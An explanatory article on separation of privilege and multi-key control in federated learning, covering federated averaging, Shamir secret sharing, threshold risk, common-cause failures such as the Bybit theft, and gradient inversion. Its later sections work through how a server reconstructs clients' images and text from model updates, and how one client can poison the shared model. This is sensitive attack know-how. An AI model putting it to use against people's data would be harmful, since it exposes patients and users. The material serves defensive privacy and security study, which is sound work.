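# Separation of privilege and multi-key access in federated and other distributed machine learning

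## The two-key principle and how federated learning works

Separation of privilege is a computer security principle that requires two or more independent keys, each held by a different party, to open something protected. Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without first copying the data into one place. The parties, called clients, may be phones or organisations. In the original design, each client trains the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results into one shared model. Google has trained next-word prediction for its Android keyboard this way, and Apple has trained speech recognition for Siri. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, also list systems trained on medical records from several hospitals and fraud detectors trained on financial data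 from several banks.

All of these systems divide the data, but the two-key principle is about control, and it is much less clear how far they divide control over what happens to the data and the model.

### Where the principle comes from

Saltzer and Schroeder gave the classic statement of the two-key principle in 1975, as one of eight principles for designing protection mechanisms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Where feasible, they wrote, a mechanism that needs two keys is "more robust and flexible" than one that opens to anybody with a single key. They credited the computer scientist Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that this observation mattered for computers. Their examples include bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people both give the correct command.

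Their reason is that once the lock is in place, its designer can keep the keys apart and give each one to a different program, organisation or person. After that, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to expose what the lock protects. The same arrangement protects against a holder who loses a key, falls for a trick or becomes dishonest, but only while the holders really are distinct.

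A key in this sense can be any condition that a request has to meet, and the lock can protect an action as well as a secret. Saltzer and Schroeder mention a user who wants a file to change only if two people agree. A current catalogue of US government security controls has renamed the principle "predicate permission". *SA-8(15) Predicate Permission*, the copy on myctrl.tools, recommends that designers consider requiring several authorised parties to consent before a highly critical operation or before access to highly sensitive data.

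Saltzer and Schroeder offered their list of principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. They also sorted security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification of it, and unauthorised denial of use, where an intruder stops legitimate users from accessing their own system. A second key helps against the first two, but it can make denial of use easier because either keyholder can block access by refusing to use a key or losing it.

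### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name and its basic algorithm, federated averaging. Training proceeds in rounds. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a typical round into five steps:

1. The server picks a sample of clients from those that are eligible. A phone might qualify only while it is idle, plugged in and on an unmetered wi-fi connection.
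2. The chosen clients download the model's current weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, along with a training program.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data and arrives at new weights.
4. The server collects the results and combines them. It may drop clients that are too slow.
5. The server changes the shared model accordingly, and the next round begins.

In step 3 a client cuts its data into small batches and works through them in turn. For each batch b it computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the model's error ℓ rises fastest, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

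w ← w − η ∇ℓ(w; b)

The learning rate η sets the size of the move. A client may go through all its data several times before reporting back. The algorithm was designed around this extra local work because communication with phones is slow and computation on them is fast by comparison. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with the standard alternative, in which each client computes one gradient per round.

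In step 4 the server averages the clients' new weights and gives each client influence in proportion to its data. Suppose that the clients in a round hold n training examples between them, that client k holds nₖ of these, and that client k finishes its local training with weights wₖ. The new shared model is then

w′ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Suppose three hospitals with 100, 300 and 600 patient records are training a model with a single weight, currently 1.00. Local training gives them new weights of 1.20, 0.90 and 1.10. The server averages these according to each hospital's share of the records, so the new weight is 0.1 × 1.20 + 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 1.10 = 1.05. A real model has millions of weights or more, and the server does the same calculation for each one. The hospitals could instead send only their changes, +0.20, −0.10 and +0.10, and the server would get the same result because it already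 has the old weight. In either form, the data a client sends is called its update.

### Many phones or a few hospitals

Federated learning with phones and federated learning with hospitals use this same algorithm but differ in most other ways. Kairouz and colleagues estimate that the phone version, called "cross-device", draws on a population of between a million and ten billion devices, of which 50 to 5,000 take part in any one round. A given phone will probably take part at most once. At least 5% of the phones in a round drop out before it ends, and the server cannot address a particular phone. The version for organisations, called "cross-silo", typically has between 2 and 100 clients. Each has a known identity, rarely fails and can join every round.

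The two settings also differ in whom the participants trust. A phone maker or app company usually runs the phone version, and its users already depend on that company. *Separation of Powers in Federated Learning* (Cheng, Eykholt and colleagues, 2021) points out that nobody presumes a central trusted authority among hospitals or banks. The participants are equals and sometimes competitors, and the server often runs in a public cloud or belongs to one of them.

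A hospital can hold a key because it will still be available next week and has staff who can refuse a request. A scheme that needs one particular phone to use its key will stall as soon as the owner unplugs the phone. Designs for phones therefore have to tolerate missing key holders or keep the keys elsewhere.

### What an attacker can do

Any claim that such a system is secure depends on what the attacker can do. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from what it sees. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) explains that, on the server side, this describes an intruder who cannot deploy new code but might store everything that arrives and analyse it afterwards. A malicious party may depart from the protocol in any way, for instance by sending false numbers or running a different program. Both terms apply to clients as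 well as servers, and neither implies that the machine's owner has bad intentions. Kairouz and colleagues define the attacker as whoever has full administrative control of the machine, "either by design or by compromising the device".

Collusion is cooperation among parties whose separation the protection depends on. A protection that holds against any one attacker can fail against two. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the server, instead of averaging the updates, adopts the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. One malicious client cannot defeat this rule, but two can if they work together. The first sends an extremely distant update, which shifts the centre of the whole group away from the honest clients. The second sends that shifted centre as its own update, and the server adopts it.

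### Three powers

A federated system contains three powers that a designer might want to put behind two keys.

The power to read a client's contribution belongs to anyone who can open an individual update. Saltzer and Schroeder called abuse of this power unauthorised release. Anyone who can alter the shared weights can change the model, and abuse of that power is unauthorised modification. A third power is the power to approve which code runs on the clients' data and which results leave the system.

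Approval is easy to overlook because the person who exercises it may never touch the data or the model. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that to find out whether a user named O'Hara can access a file, one must check O'Hara's permissions, then whether O'Hara can change those permissions, then whether O'Hara can change the rule about who may change them, and so on. Similarly, a company that cannot currently read model updates may be able to give itself access by shipping new software.

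### Does federated learning already apply the principle?

Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether the two-key principle fits machine learning. In *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems*, Abadi, Erlingsson and colleagues (2017) considered how Saltzer and Schroeder's principles apply to two methods of private training. Noisy stochastic gradient descent limits the effect of each training example on the model and adds random noise. PATE trains a model on the noisy votes of other models, each trained on a separate part of the data. Abadi and colleagues found separation of privilege difficult to apply to either method, and suggested that it "may perhaps apply to a separate, outer level of protection". They had discussed the matter with Schroeder, who commented on a draft.

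Papernot, one of the co-authors, was more positive a year later in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018). He called federated learning a prominent framework that implements separation of privilege, because clients compute updates on their own data and the system aggregates only those updates.

These verdicts concern different things, and the first seems right about its own subject. Noisy training and PATE limit what a finished model gives away, and they limit it equally for everybody who asks. They don't control who gets access, so a second key would have nothing to unlock. But somebody still has to run the training and add the noise. Google had launched more than thirty keyboard language models with a formal privacy guarantee by 2024, and Daly and colleagues state that the guarantee assumes the server adds the noise honestly. An outer level of protection would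 address that assumption. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), which describes a Google platform for processing client data, also puts the idea at this outer level. It lists separation of duties, which means giving people non-overlapping roles in a task, among the design principles of the platform that surrounds the computation.

Papernot's claim holds less well for plain federated averaging. The first problem is that the server can read every client's update without anyone's consent. In the example, it receives 1.20, 0.90 and 1.10 separately, each from a hospital it can identify. Even an honest-but-curious server could exploit this access, since researchers have reconstructed training examples from updates, an attack known as gradient inversion. Cheng and colleagues add that the server sees far more than its job requires. Averaging treats each weight separately, so no single machine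 needs to hold a client's complete update.

Papernot's view has some merit, because a thief who wants the raw records of all three hospitals must break into each hospital instead of one central database. But a single key still opens each hospital's records, whereas a safe-deposit box has two locks. McMahan and colleagues conceded in the original paper that clients must still place some trust in the server.

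The power to change the model is less well protected, because the server and every client each have it. Suppose that the smallest hospital, with a tenth of the data, wants the new weight to be 5.00. The other two contribute 0.27 and 0.66 to the average. The attacker needs to contribute the remaining 4.07, so it reports a weight of 40.7. If the server took a plain average that ignored the amount of data, a report of 13.0 would be enough. Blanchard and colleagues proved more generally that whenever the server adds up the updates with fixed non-zero weights, a single bad participant can force the sum to any value. Their attacker knows what everyone else has sent, which a real client normally does not, but the attack barely depends on this knowledge. A hospital that guesses that the others will stay at 1.00 reports 41.0 and moves the model to 5.03.

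This proof holds for any number of clients, although with a thousand equal clients the attacker has to send a larger number. Yet Kairouz and colleagues judge, in a later version of their survey, that an attacker with one client may be insignificant among phones but could have an enormous effect among a few organisations. The difference must come mainly from how often the attacker can take part. One phone among hundreds of millions may never take part twice, and later rounds can undo the damage, while a hospital can attack in every round. They also note that an attacker who takes over the server can easily corrupt the model. The proof by Blanchard and colleagues does not cover that case because it assumes the server is reliable.

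Only the service provider has the power to approve. In step 2 the clients download their training program from the server, and the provider's engineers decide when training stops and which model to launch. According to Daly and colleagues, a phone's owner could decline to take part in Google's older system and could, with substantial effort, inspect the software on the phone. The owner could not verify what ran on the server. Google's newer system ties each upload to a published list of the programs that may process it.

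Distribution does not by itself make a two-key system, because in the plain protocol one party can exercise each of the three powers alone. Papernot also mentioned two designs that come closer to one. In the encode-shuffle-analyse design, an intermediary mixes the clients' reports before an analyst sees them, and several organisations could share the mixing. In the second design, a developer could train several models on independent data pipelines, so that an attacker who corrupts one pipeline affects only one model.

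## Splitting a secret among several holders, and what a threshold is worth

To require two keys for an action, a designer needs a secret that no holder can use alone. The secret is usually a cryptographic key, a long number that decrypts data or signs orders. Secret sharing turns that number into several shares and gives each one to a different holder. In a proper scheme, one share reveals nothing about the number. Dividing up the digits would not achieve this, because a thief with half of them would only have to guess the other half.

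### Additive sharing

The simplest scheme needs every share to recover the secret. It uses arithmetic modulo a prime number. Modulo 17, for example, the count runs from 0 to 16 and then starts again, so 24 becomes 7. Suppose the secret is 7 and there are three holders. The dealer, who splits the secret, picks two shares at random, say 12 and 4. The third share must then be 8, because 12 + 4 + 8 = 24, which is 7 modulo 17.

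Two holders who pool their shares still learn nothing about the secret. The first two know that their shares add up to 16, but the missing share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each possibility would give a different secret.

The drawback is that losing one share makes the secret unrecoverable. This happened in the 2025 election of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a society of cryptographers. Three trustees each held part of the key to the encrypted ballots, and counting the votes required all three. According to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, one trustee permanently lost his part. The members had to vote again, from 21 November to 20 December (IACR, 2025). For the rerun, the association required only two out of three trustees to count the votes.

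### Shamir's scheme

In a threshold scheme, any t of n holders can open the secret. Shamir introduced his in *How to Share a Secret* (1979) with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock a cabinet so that any six of them can open it but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they need 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. There are 462 possible groups of five, and each group needs its own lock that none of its members can open.

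Shamir replaced the padlocks with geometry. Two points determine a straight line, but many lines pass through one point. For a threshold of 2 of 3, the dealer makes the secret the height of a line at x = 0 and picks the slope at random. With a secret of 7 and a slope of 3, the line is

f(x) = 7 + 3x (modulo 17)

and the three shares are f(1) = 10, f(2) = 13 and f(3) = 16. Holders 1 and 2 see the line rise by 3 in one step, so they go one step back from 10 and find 7. Holders 1 and 3 see it rise by 6 in two steps, which is again 3 per step, and they also arrive at 7.

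Holder 1 alone knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 10 modulo 17. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 10, or 12 with a slope of 15, because 12 + 15 = 27, which is 10 modulo 17. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to choose any slope, so the share doesn't make any secret more likely than another. More computing power would not help. With ordinary whole numbers instead of clock arithmetic, holder 2 could tell that the secret is odd, because 13 would be the secret plus twice the slope. Real systems use a far larger prime to make the secret hard to guess.

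Higher thresholds use polynomials of higher degree, because t points determine a polynomial of degree t − 1. A 3-of-5 scheme, for example, hides the secret s in the quadratic f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x², with a₁ and a₂ chosen at random. Each share is no bigger than the secret. The dealer can issue new shares without changing the existing ones, and can give some holders more shares than others, such as three for a company's president and one for everyone else.

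Shares can also be added together, as Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) explain in *Efficient Dropout-resilient Aggregation for Privacy-preserving Machine Learning*. Suppose a second dealer shares the secret 5 with the line 5 + 6x, which gives shares of 11, 0 and 6. Each holder adds its two shares, which gives 4, 13 and 5. Any two of these sums are enough to recover 12, the sum of the secrets, although no holder has learned the 7 or the 5. This is useful in federated learning, where the server needs only a total.

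The scheme protects the secret only while it is in pieces. The dealer has the whole secret, and so does any machine that reassembles it. In Shamir's example, a company's executives carry shares on magnetic cards, and a cheque-signing device combines any three into a temporary copy of the signing key. An attacker who controls the device during a signing gets the whole key from that one machine, so Shamir's claim that the device needs no protection against inspection, because it stores no secret, is true only while it is idle. Threshold decryption avoids the risk of exposing the whole key on one machine by never assembling it.

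A malicious holder can also submit a false share. If holder 1 reports 11 instead of 10, holders 1 and 2 will compute a secret of 9 and cannot detect the error. With a third share, the holders could tell that a share was false, because the three points would not fall on a line, but they could not tell which one.

### Secrecy against availability

An owner who fears losing a key can copy it, but every copy is another place to steal it from. Splitting the key into shares avoids much of this trade-off. Shamir pointed out that the owner of a 3-of-5 secret can lose two shares and still recover it from the other three, while a thief who has copied two of those three cannot.

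Suppose that over a year an attacker compromises each holder with probability p, and that each holder is offline with probability q when the owner needs the secret. If the holders are independent of one another, then

P(breach) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = t to n

P(lockout) = Σ C(n, k) qᵏ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = n − t + 1 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k holders out of n. For 3 of 5 and p = 1%, the main term is 10 × 0.01³ × 0.99², or about 0.00001. A lockout requires three holders to be offline at once, which for q = 5% has a probability of about 0.0012. The table gives the results for every threshold with five holders.

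| Holders needed, out of five | Probability of breach | Probability of lockout |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 (five copies of the key) | 0.049 | 0.0000003 |
| Any 2 | 0.00098 | 0.00003 |
| Any 3 | 0.00001 | 0.0012 |
| Any 4 | 0.00000005 | 0.023 |
| All 5 | 0.0000000001 | 0.23 |

A single key with a single holder has a breach probability of 0.01 and a lockout probability of 0.05. Giving copies to five holders almost removes the risk of lockout but makes a breach about five times as likely. If all five holders must take part, the owner is locked out almost one time in four. The 3-of-5 arrangement is about a thousand times less likely than the single key to be breached and about forty times less likely to lock the owner out. At the same rates, the cryptographers' move from requiring all three trustees to requiring two of three would cut their lockout risk from 14% to 0.7%, but raise their breach risk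 from one in a million to about three in ten thousand.

Holders can also block access deliberately by withholding their shares, and Shamir warned that such vetoes can paralyse a group. A threshold makes a veto harder because blocking access takes n − t + 1 holders, or three in a 3-of-5 scheme.

In federated learning, the clients themselves may hold the shares. *LightSecAgg* (So et al., 2021) describes secure aggregation, which lets the server learn only the sum of the clients' updates. In the standard protocol, clients hold shares of each other's secrets so that the server can still compute the sum if some clients drop out. If up to T of N clients may collude and up to D may drop out, the threshold must be greater than T but no greater than N − D, which is possible only if N − D > T. If 30 of 100 phones may drop out, no threshold can protect against more than 69 colluders.

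A thief can collect shares slowly, so the risk grows over time if the shares never change. A 1% annual risk for each holder becomes almost 10% over ten years, and the risk of a 3-of-5 breach rises to about 0.0075. Shamir's remedy is to draw a new curve through the same secret from time to time. If the dealer replaces 7 + 3x with 7 + 11x, the shares become 1, 12 and 6. A thief who combines holder 1's old share of 10 with holder 2's new share of 12 gets 8 instead of the secret, 7. Yearly replacement would reduce the ten-year risk to about 0.0001, as long as the holders destroy their old shares. Replacement doesn't protect against an intruder who is still inside a holder's system and can read each new share as it arrives.

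### When holders fail together

All of these figures assume independence. Now add a common-cause failure, a single event that compromises all five holders at once, with a probability of 0.1%. The chance of a breach in the 3-of-5 scheme becomes

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.00101

which is about a hundred times higher than before. Extra keys barely help. A 5-of-9 scheme makes independent break-ins about 800 times less likely to succeed, but lowers the total risk by only 1%. Halving the chance of the common event cuts the total almost in half.

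Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost $1.46 billion to a common-cause failure on 21 February 2025. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that its wallet released funds only after at least three people had signed. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that the attackers broke into the computer of a developer at Safe{Wallet}, which supplied the wallet software, and altered the web page on which the signers reviewed transactions. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) notes that every signer used that page. It showed them a routine transfer while they were signing a change to the program that controlled the wallet. The signers did not check the full details on their separate signing devices, and the attackers got the signatures they needed without stealing any keys.

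Bybit's signers shared a piece of software, but holders can fail together even when they share no software. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They studied N-version programming, in which several teams write a program to the same specification and a majority vote decides the output. Its promised reliability comes from multiplying small probabilities, as in the table above.

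Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, write 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

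The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. Given these failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs if their failures had been independent. They failed together on 1,255, far too many to explain by chance. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs written in different states also failed together. Version 20, from California, failed on all 323 inputs that version 8, from Virginia, failed on.

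About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for instance, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is untrue when the computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make the same mistakes there.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students disputed the result. Knight and Leveson quote their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics blamed a "casual programming process", inadequate testing and the small size of the problem. They pointed to their own study of six versions, in which programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of faults was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that this study had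 never tested for independence, and that different faults can still make two programs fail on the same input. They added that the UCLA specification prescribed the algorithms in detail, which left the versions little room to differ.

*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports a later NASA test of 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to the one the critics favoured. It also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly, were both co-authors. Knight and Leveson had the stronger case on independence, but their own figures also show that separate development helped. A single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, and a majority of three versions failed on about 40. If the versions had failed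 independently, the majority would have failed on about one.

Cheap AI-written code has revived interest in the method, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Versions written by the same AI model would have less claim to independence than Knight and Leveson's, which different students wrote.

Random tests probably understate the danger for key holders, since an attacker who finds a shared fault can trigger it everywhere on purpose. In July 2025 attackers did this with ToolShell, a pair of flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Eye Security's *From SOC Alert Triage to SharePoint Mass Exploitation* (2025) reports that a scan of more than 23,000 servers found over 400 compromised. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Tops Hit List as 396 SharePoint Systems Compromised Globally* gives an earlier count of 396, across at least 145 organisations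 in 41 countries.

The intruders stole the servers' machine keys, which a server uses to sign data it will later trust. With those keys they could return even after the owner had repaired the flaw. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, therefore told owners in *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025) to replace the keys, install the update and then replace the keys again. CISA (2026) later warned that attackers were stealing machine keys through new flaws, which affected every supported version of SharePoint that organisations run on their own servers.

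Fewer than 2% of the scanned servers were compromised, so a shared flaw need not expose every holder. That is less reassuring when the secret is valuable, because Eye Security told Infosecurity Magazine that the attackers seemed to pick targets of strategic value. Microsoft had released a patch on 8 July, more than a week before the main attacks, and Eye Security believes that servers with the patch were immune to them. If five holders in five countries had all run unpatched SharePoint, the same flaw could have exposed all five shares.

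### Checking that holders are independent

The 0.1% in the calculation above is an assumption, and nobody is likely to measure such a figure for a real group of holders. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, similarly concluded that experiments cannot establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. A designer can still look for things that the holders have in common. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware engineers already search for common failure modes and change their designs to remove them.

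| What holders may share | How one event could defeat them | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | One owner or major customer orders them to cooperate | Trace ownership, funding and contracts, and find out who can dismiss each holder's staff |
| Jurisdiction | One court or government compels them | List where each holder is incorporated, where it stores its share and where its staff live, and do the same for its cloud provider |
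| Software | One flaw or malicious update opens them all | Compare full inventories, including operating systems, cryptographic libraries, update services and the screens on which people approve requests |
| Hardware maker | One defect in a chip or its built-in software exposes them all | Compare the chips and firmware versions inside the machines, since different brands may use the same parts |
| Administrators | One person or contractor can log in everywhere | List every account that can log in, reset passwords, install updates or restore backups, then test whether one holder's staff can reach another's share |

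Organisational independence is often the hardest condition to meet in federated learning. Liu and colleagues point out that when a single company or government deploys all the servers, it is not easy to guarantee that they will not collude.

For anything the holders have in common, the designer can count how many shares an attacker would gain by controlling it. If three of the five holders in a 3-of-5 scheme use the same contractor to back up their shares, one break-in at the contractor reveals the secret, so the real threshold is one. If only two holders use the contractor, the attacker needs one more share after the break-in. Even then, if the contractor and each holder have a 1% chance of a break-in, the risk of a breach is about thirty times that for five independent holders.

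## What keeping data on the clients protects, and what their updates reveal

Plain federated averaging makes it harder to steal all 1,000 records from the three hospitals in the earlier example, although it doesn't protect anything with a second key. If each organisation has an independent 1% chance of a break-in each year, the annual chance that every record is stolen falls from 1% with a pooled database to one in a million when each hospital keeps its own records.

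The hospitals need the records to treat patients, however, so they keep their own copies with or without federated learning. The chance that at least one hospital loses its records is about 3% a year, and federated learning does not reduce it. The benefit is that nobody makes an extra copy.

### What disappears with the central store

The Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's institutions, similarly write in *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025) that without central storage, a breach is very unlikely to affect all the personal data used in training. They also expect organisations to keep better control over who uses their data and for what.

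Whoever holds a central database can run a new analysis on it without asking anyone. In a federated system, the same party has to send the clients a new program, which a hospital can refuse to run. Phones offer less protection against reuse, since the company that wants the new analysis usually supplies the program too. Centrally stored data also tends to remain in backups, logs and analysts' own copies after it is no longer needed. A server that never received the raw records cannot keep them by accident, although it can keep the updates.

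Each client remains a target. AEPD and EDPS warn that an attacker can pick the weakest client, and that phone owners generally lack the expertise and resources that organisations can put into security. An intruder on a client gets its records and every version of the shared model that the client receives.

### Whether an update is personal data

European data protection law applies to the updates if they contain personal data. According to AEPD and EDPS, the organisation responsible for the data has to decide case by case, at the start of the project, whether anyone could extract information about a person in the training data from what the clients send. If so, it needs safeguards. The two regulators caution against assuming that updates are anonymous, but they consider updates less risky to exchange than the data itself. In their view, reconstructing the data from updates is complicated,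 works for only a fraction of the data and may be impossible in most cases. Their paper describes the technology and does not set EDPS policy.

The UK Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024) advises organisations to consider attackers who observe gradients, follow the model's changes over time, single out one client's update or manipulate the model.

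These assessments can decide whether a project continues. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that the weights each provider sent might contain sensitive information that an attacker could reconstruct. The pilot went no further, although Valadi and colleagues say it had clear potential. They add that Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that organisations assess the risks properly.

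### How a gradient can contain the whole input

In the simplest case, an update contains an exact copy of the training example. Consider one neuron in a linear layer, which multiplies its input x by a set of weights w and adds a number b, called the bias:

z = w · x + b

During training, the client works out how fast the model's error ℓ changes as z changes. This rate is the neuron's error signal, δ = ∂ℓ/∂z. A small increase in the weight wⱼ raises z by xⱼ times that amount, while a small increase in the bias raises z by exactly that amount. The chain rule therefore gives

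∂ℓ/∂wⱼ = δ xⱼ  and  ∂ℓ/∂b = δ

For a neuron with error signal δ, the weight gradient is the input multiplied by δ, and the bias gradient is δ. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the input, unless δ is zero. In a layer with many neurons, each neuron has its own row of weight gradients and its own bias gradient, so any one neuron with a non-zero δ is enough to recover the input.

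Suppose the input is (3, −1) and the error signal is 0.5. The client sends a weight gradient of (1.5, −0.5) and a bias gradient of 0.5. The server divides 1.5 by 0.5 to get 3, and −0.5 by 0.5 to get −1. This calculation doesn't require the label or any information about how wrong the model was.

Sending new weights instead of gradients would not help. With a learning rate of 0.1 and one training step, the weights change by (−0.15, 0.05) and the bias changes by −0.05. The server can find these changes by subtracting the old values from the new ones, and dividing the weight changes by the bias change still gives (3, −1). This is the raw record if the layer is the first in the network, or intermediate values computed from the record if the layer comes later.

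Clients usually train on several examples at a time, which blends the gradients. If the batch also contains the example (1, 5), with an error signal of 0.25 at the same neuron, the weight gradients add up to (1.75, 0.75) and the bias gradients to 0.75. Dividing the first sum by the second gives (2.33, 1), which matches neither example.

Blending fails to hide an example when no other example in the batch activates a particular neuron. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever z is negative. An example that leaves such a neuron at zero contributes nothing to its gradients, so when only one example activates the neuron, those gradients reveal that example exactly.

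*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes how a server can use each recovered example to recover others. Suppose that another neuron responds only to (1, 5). The server reads the example from that neuron and runs it through its own copy of the model to calculate its contribution to the other neurons' gradients. This calculation requires the example's label, so the server tries each label until the predicted gradient matches the observed one. If none matches, the candidate was a blend of examples and the server discards it. If one does, the server subtracts (0.25, 1.25) from the original neuron's weight gradient and 0.25 from its bias gradient. That leaves (1.5, −0.5) and 0.5, which give (3, −1).

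### Servers that only watch

Zhu, Liu and Han introduced gradient inversion in 2019. They assumed an honest-but-curious server and attacked LeNet, a small image-recognition network. Their attacker starts with random noise, calculates the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the noise until its gradient resembles the client's. According to Valadi and colleagues, Geiping and colleagues extended the method in 2020 to higher-resolution images and the much deeper ResNets. Their version compares the directions of the two gradients and favours images with smooth areas, which natural photographs tend to have.

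Matching gradients gets harder as the batch grows. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) reported that the largest batch any attack had handled was 100. That figure overstates what the method can generally do. Gong, Zhang and colleagues ran the 2020 attack on five image datasets in *ARES* (2026) and got recognisable images from some batches of 32 and 64, but from no batches of 256.

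Text was harder to attack at first, because an attacker cannot nudge one word gradually into another. *DAGER* (2024) turns this into an advantage. A language model represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a list of d numbers called an embedding. The attacker looks at one set of weights in the model's first attention layer, where the gradient is

∂ℓ/∂W = Zᵀ · ∂ℓ/∂Q

The rows of Z are the embeddings of the client's tokens, and ∂ℓ/∂Q contains their error signals. This is the linear-layer formula again, but with many inputs combined. The server cannot separate them directly, but it has the full vocabulary and can test whether each token could be one of the inputs.

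If each embedding had three numbers, the blends from a batch of two tokens would form a plane, and any other token's embedding would almost certainly lie outside it. The blends from three tokens would fill the whole space, so every word in the vocabulary would pass the test. The attack therefore works only if the batch contains fewer tokens than an embedding has numbers.

GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, has embeddings of 768 numbers. In one batch of 32 sequences with 391 tokens in total, the test reduced about 50,000 possible opening tokens to fewer than 300. A similar test on the second attention layer left only the 32 correct ones, and the attacker could then rebuild each sequence one token at a time.

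*DAGER* reports near-perfect text recovery from LLaMA-2 7B, whose embeddings have 4,096 numbers. With batches of 128 short texts, the reconstructions scored between 98% and 99.7% on ROUGE-1, a measure of how many individual tokens match. Reconstructions from GPT-2 scored between 0% and 30% because the same batches contained too many tokens for a model of its size, so this attack is a greater risk with larger models.

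The test needs precise gradients, however, and a little random noise defeats it. Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, replaced the pass-or-fail test with a search that moves trial embeddings as close as possible to the space of permitted blends. Their server also sees one client's gradients, and it knows how many sequences the batch contains and how long each one is. They attacked Gemma-3-4B, a Google model, with sequences of 16 tokens:

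| Sequences in the batch | DAGER, no noise | TIGER, no noise | TIGER, noise of 0.00001 | TIGER, noise of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.7% | 98.8% | 97.4% | 71.1% |
| 2 | 92.2% | 98.9% | 89.8% | 38.1% |
| 4 | 90.6% | 99.1% | 92.9% | 27.8% |
| 8 | 85.8% | 92.2% | 83.9% | 19.4% |

The percentages are ROUGE-1 scores, and the noise figures are the standard deviation of the noise in each number of the gradient. DAGER scored zero at every noise level. Storing the gradients at lower precision also reduced DAGER's score to zero, while TIGER's fell only from 99.1% to 94.5% on batches of four.

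The noise in these tests was mild. Kalikman and colleagues found that Gemma learned about as well as before until the noise exceeded 0.01, ten times the highest level in the table, so a client could add more noise than TIGER was tested against without making the model much worse. They also did not test TIGER against differential privacy, which combines noise with limits on each example's influence. TIGER does less well on encoders, language models in which every token can affect every other. It scored 60% on batches of 16 with EmbeddingGemma-300M, but noise of 0.00001 cut this to 22%, no better than an older attack.

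Exact recovery has also improved for networks that begin with a linear layer and ReLU neurons. *SPEAR++* (2025) made an earlier attack on such networks practical for larger batches. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi put its limit at about 65 examples for a layer of 1,000 neurons. Their own attack, which extracts examples one at a time, recovered 94.7% of ImageNet photographs from batches of 128 without any tampering. They report 94–100% recovery for batches of up to 128, but at 128 only two of their eight datasets reached that range, and the attack recovered less than 2% of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Recovery of ImageNet photographs fell to 17.5% in a batch of 256.

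The attack recovers unusual examples first, because they activate neurons that few others do. In one batch of 256 images, it recovered 61, mostly unusual ones, and then stalled. An average recovery rate can therefore understate the risk to a patient whose record is unlike anyone else's.

### Servers that alter the model

A malicious server can choose weights that make the clients' updates more revealing. Clients expect new weights every round, so the server does not have to change their software. Gong and colleagues point out that an intruder who gains temporary access to an honest server could do the same.

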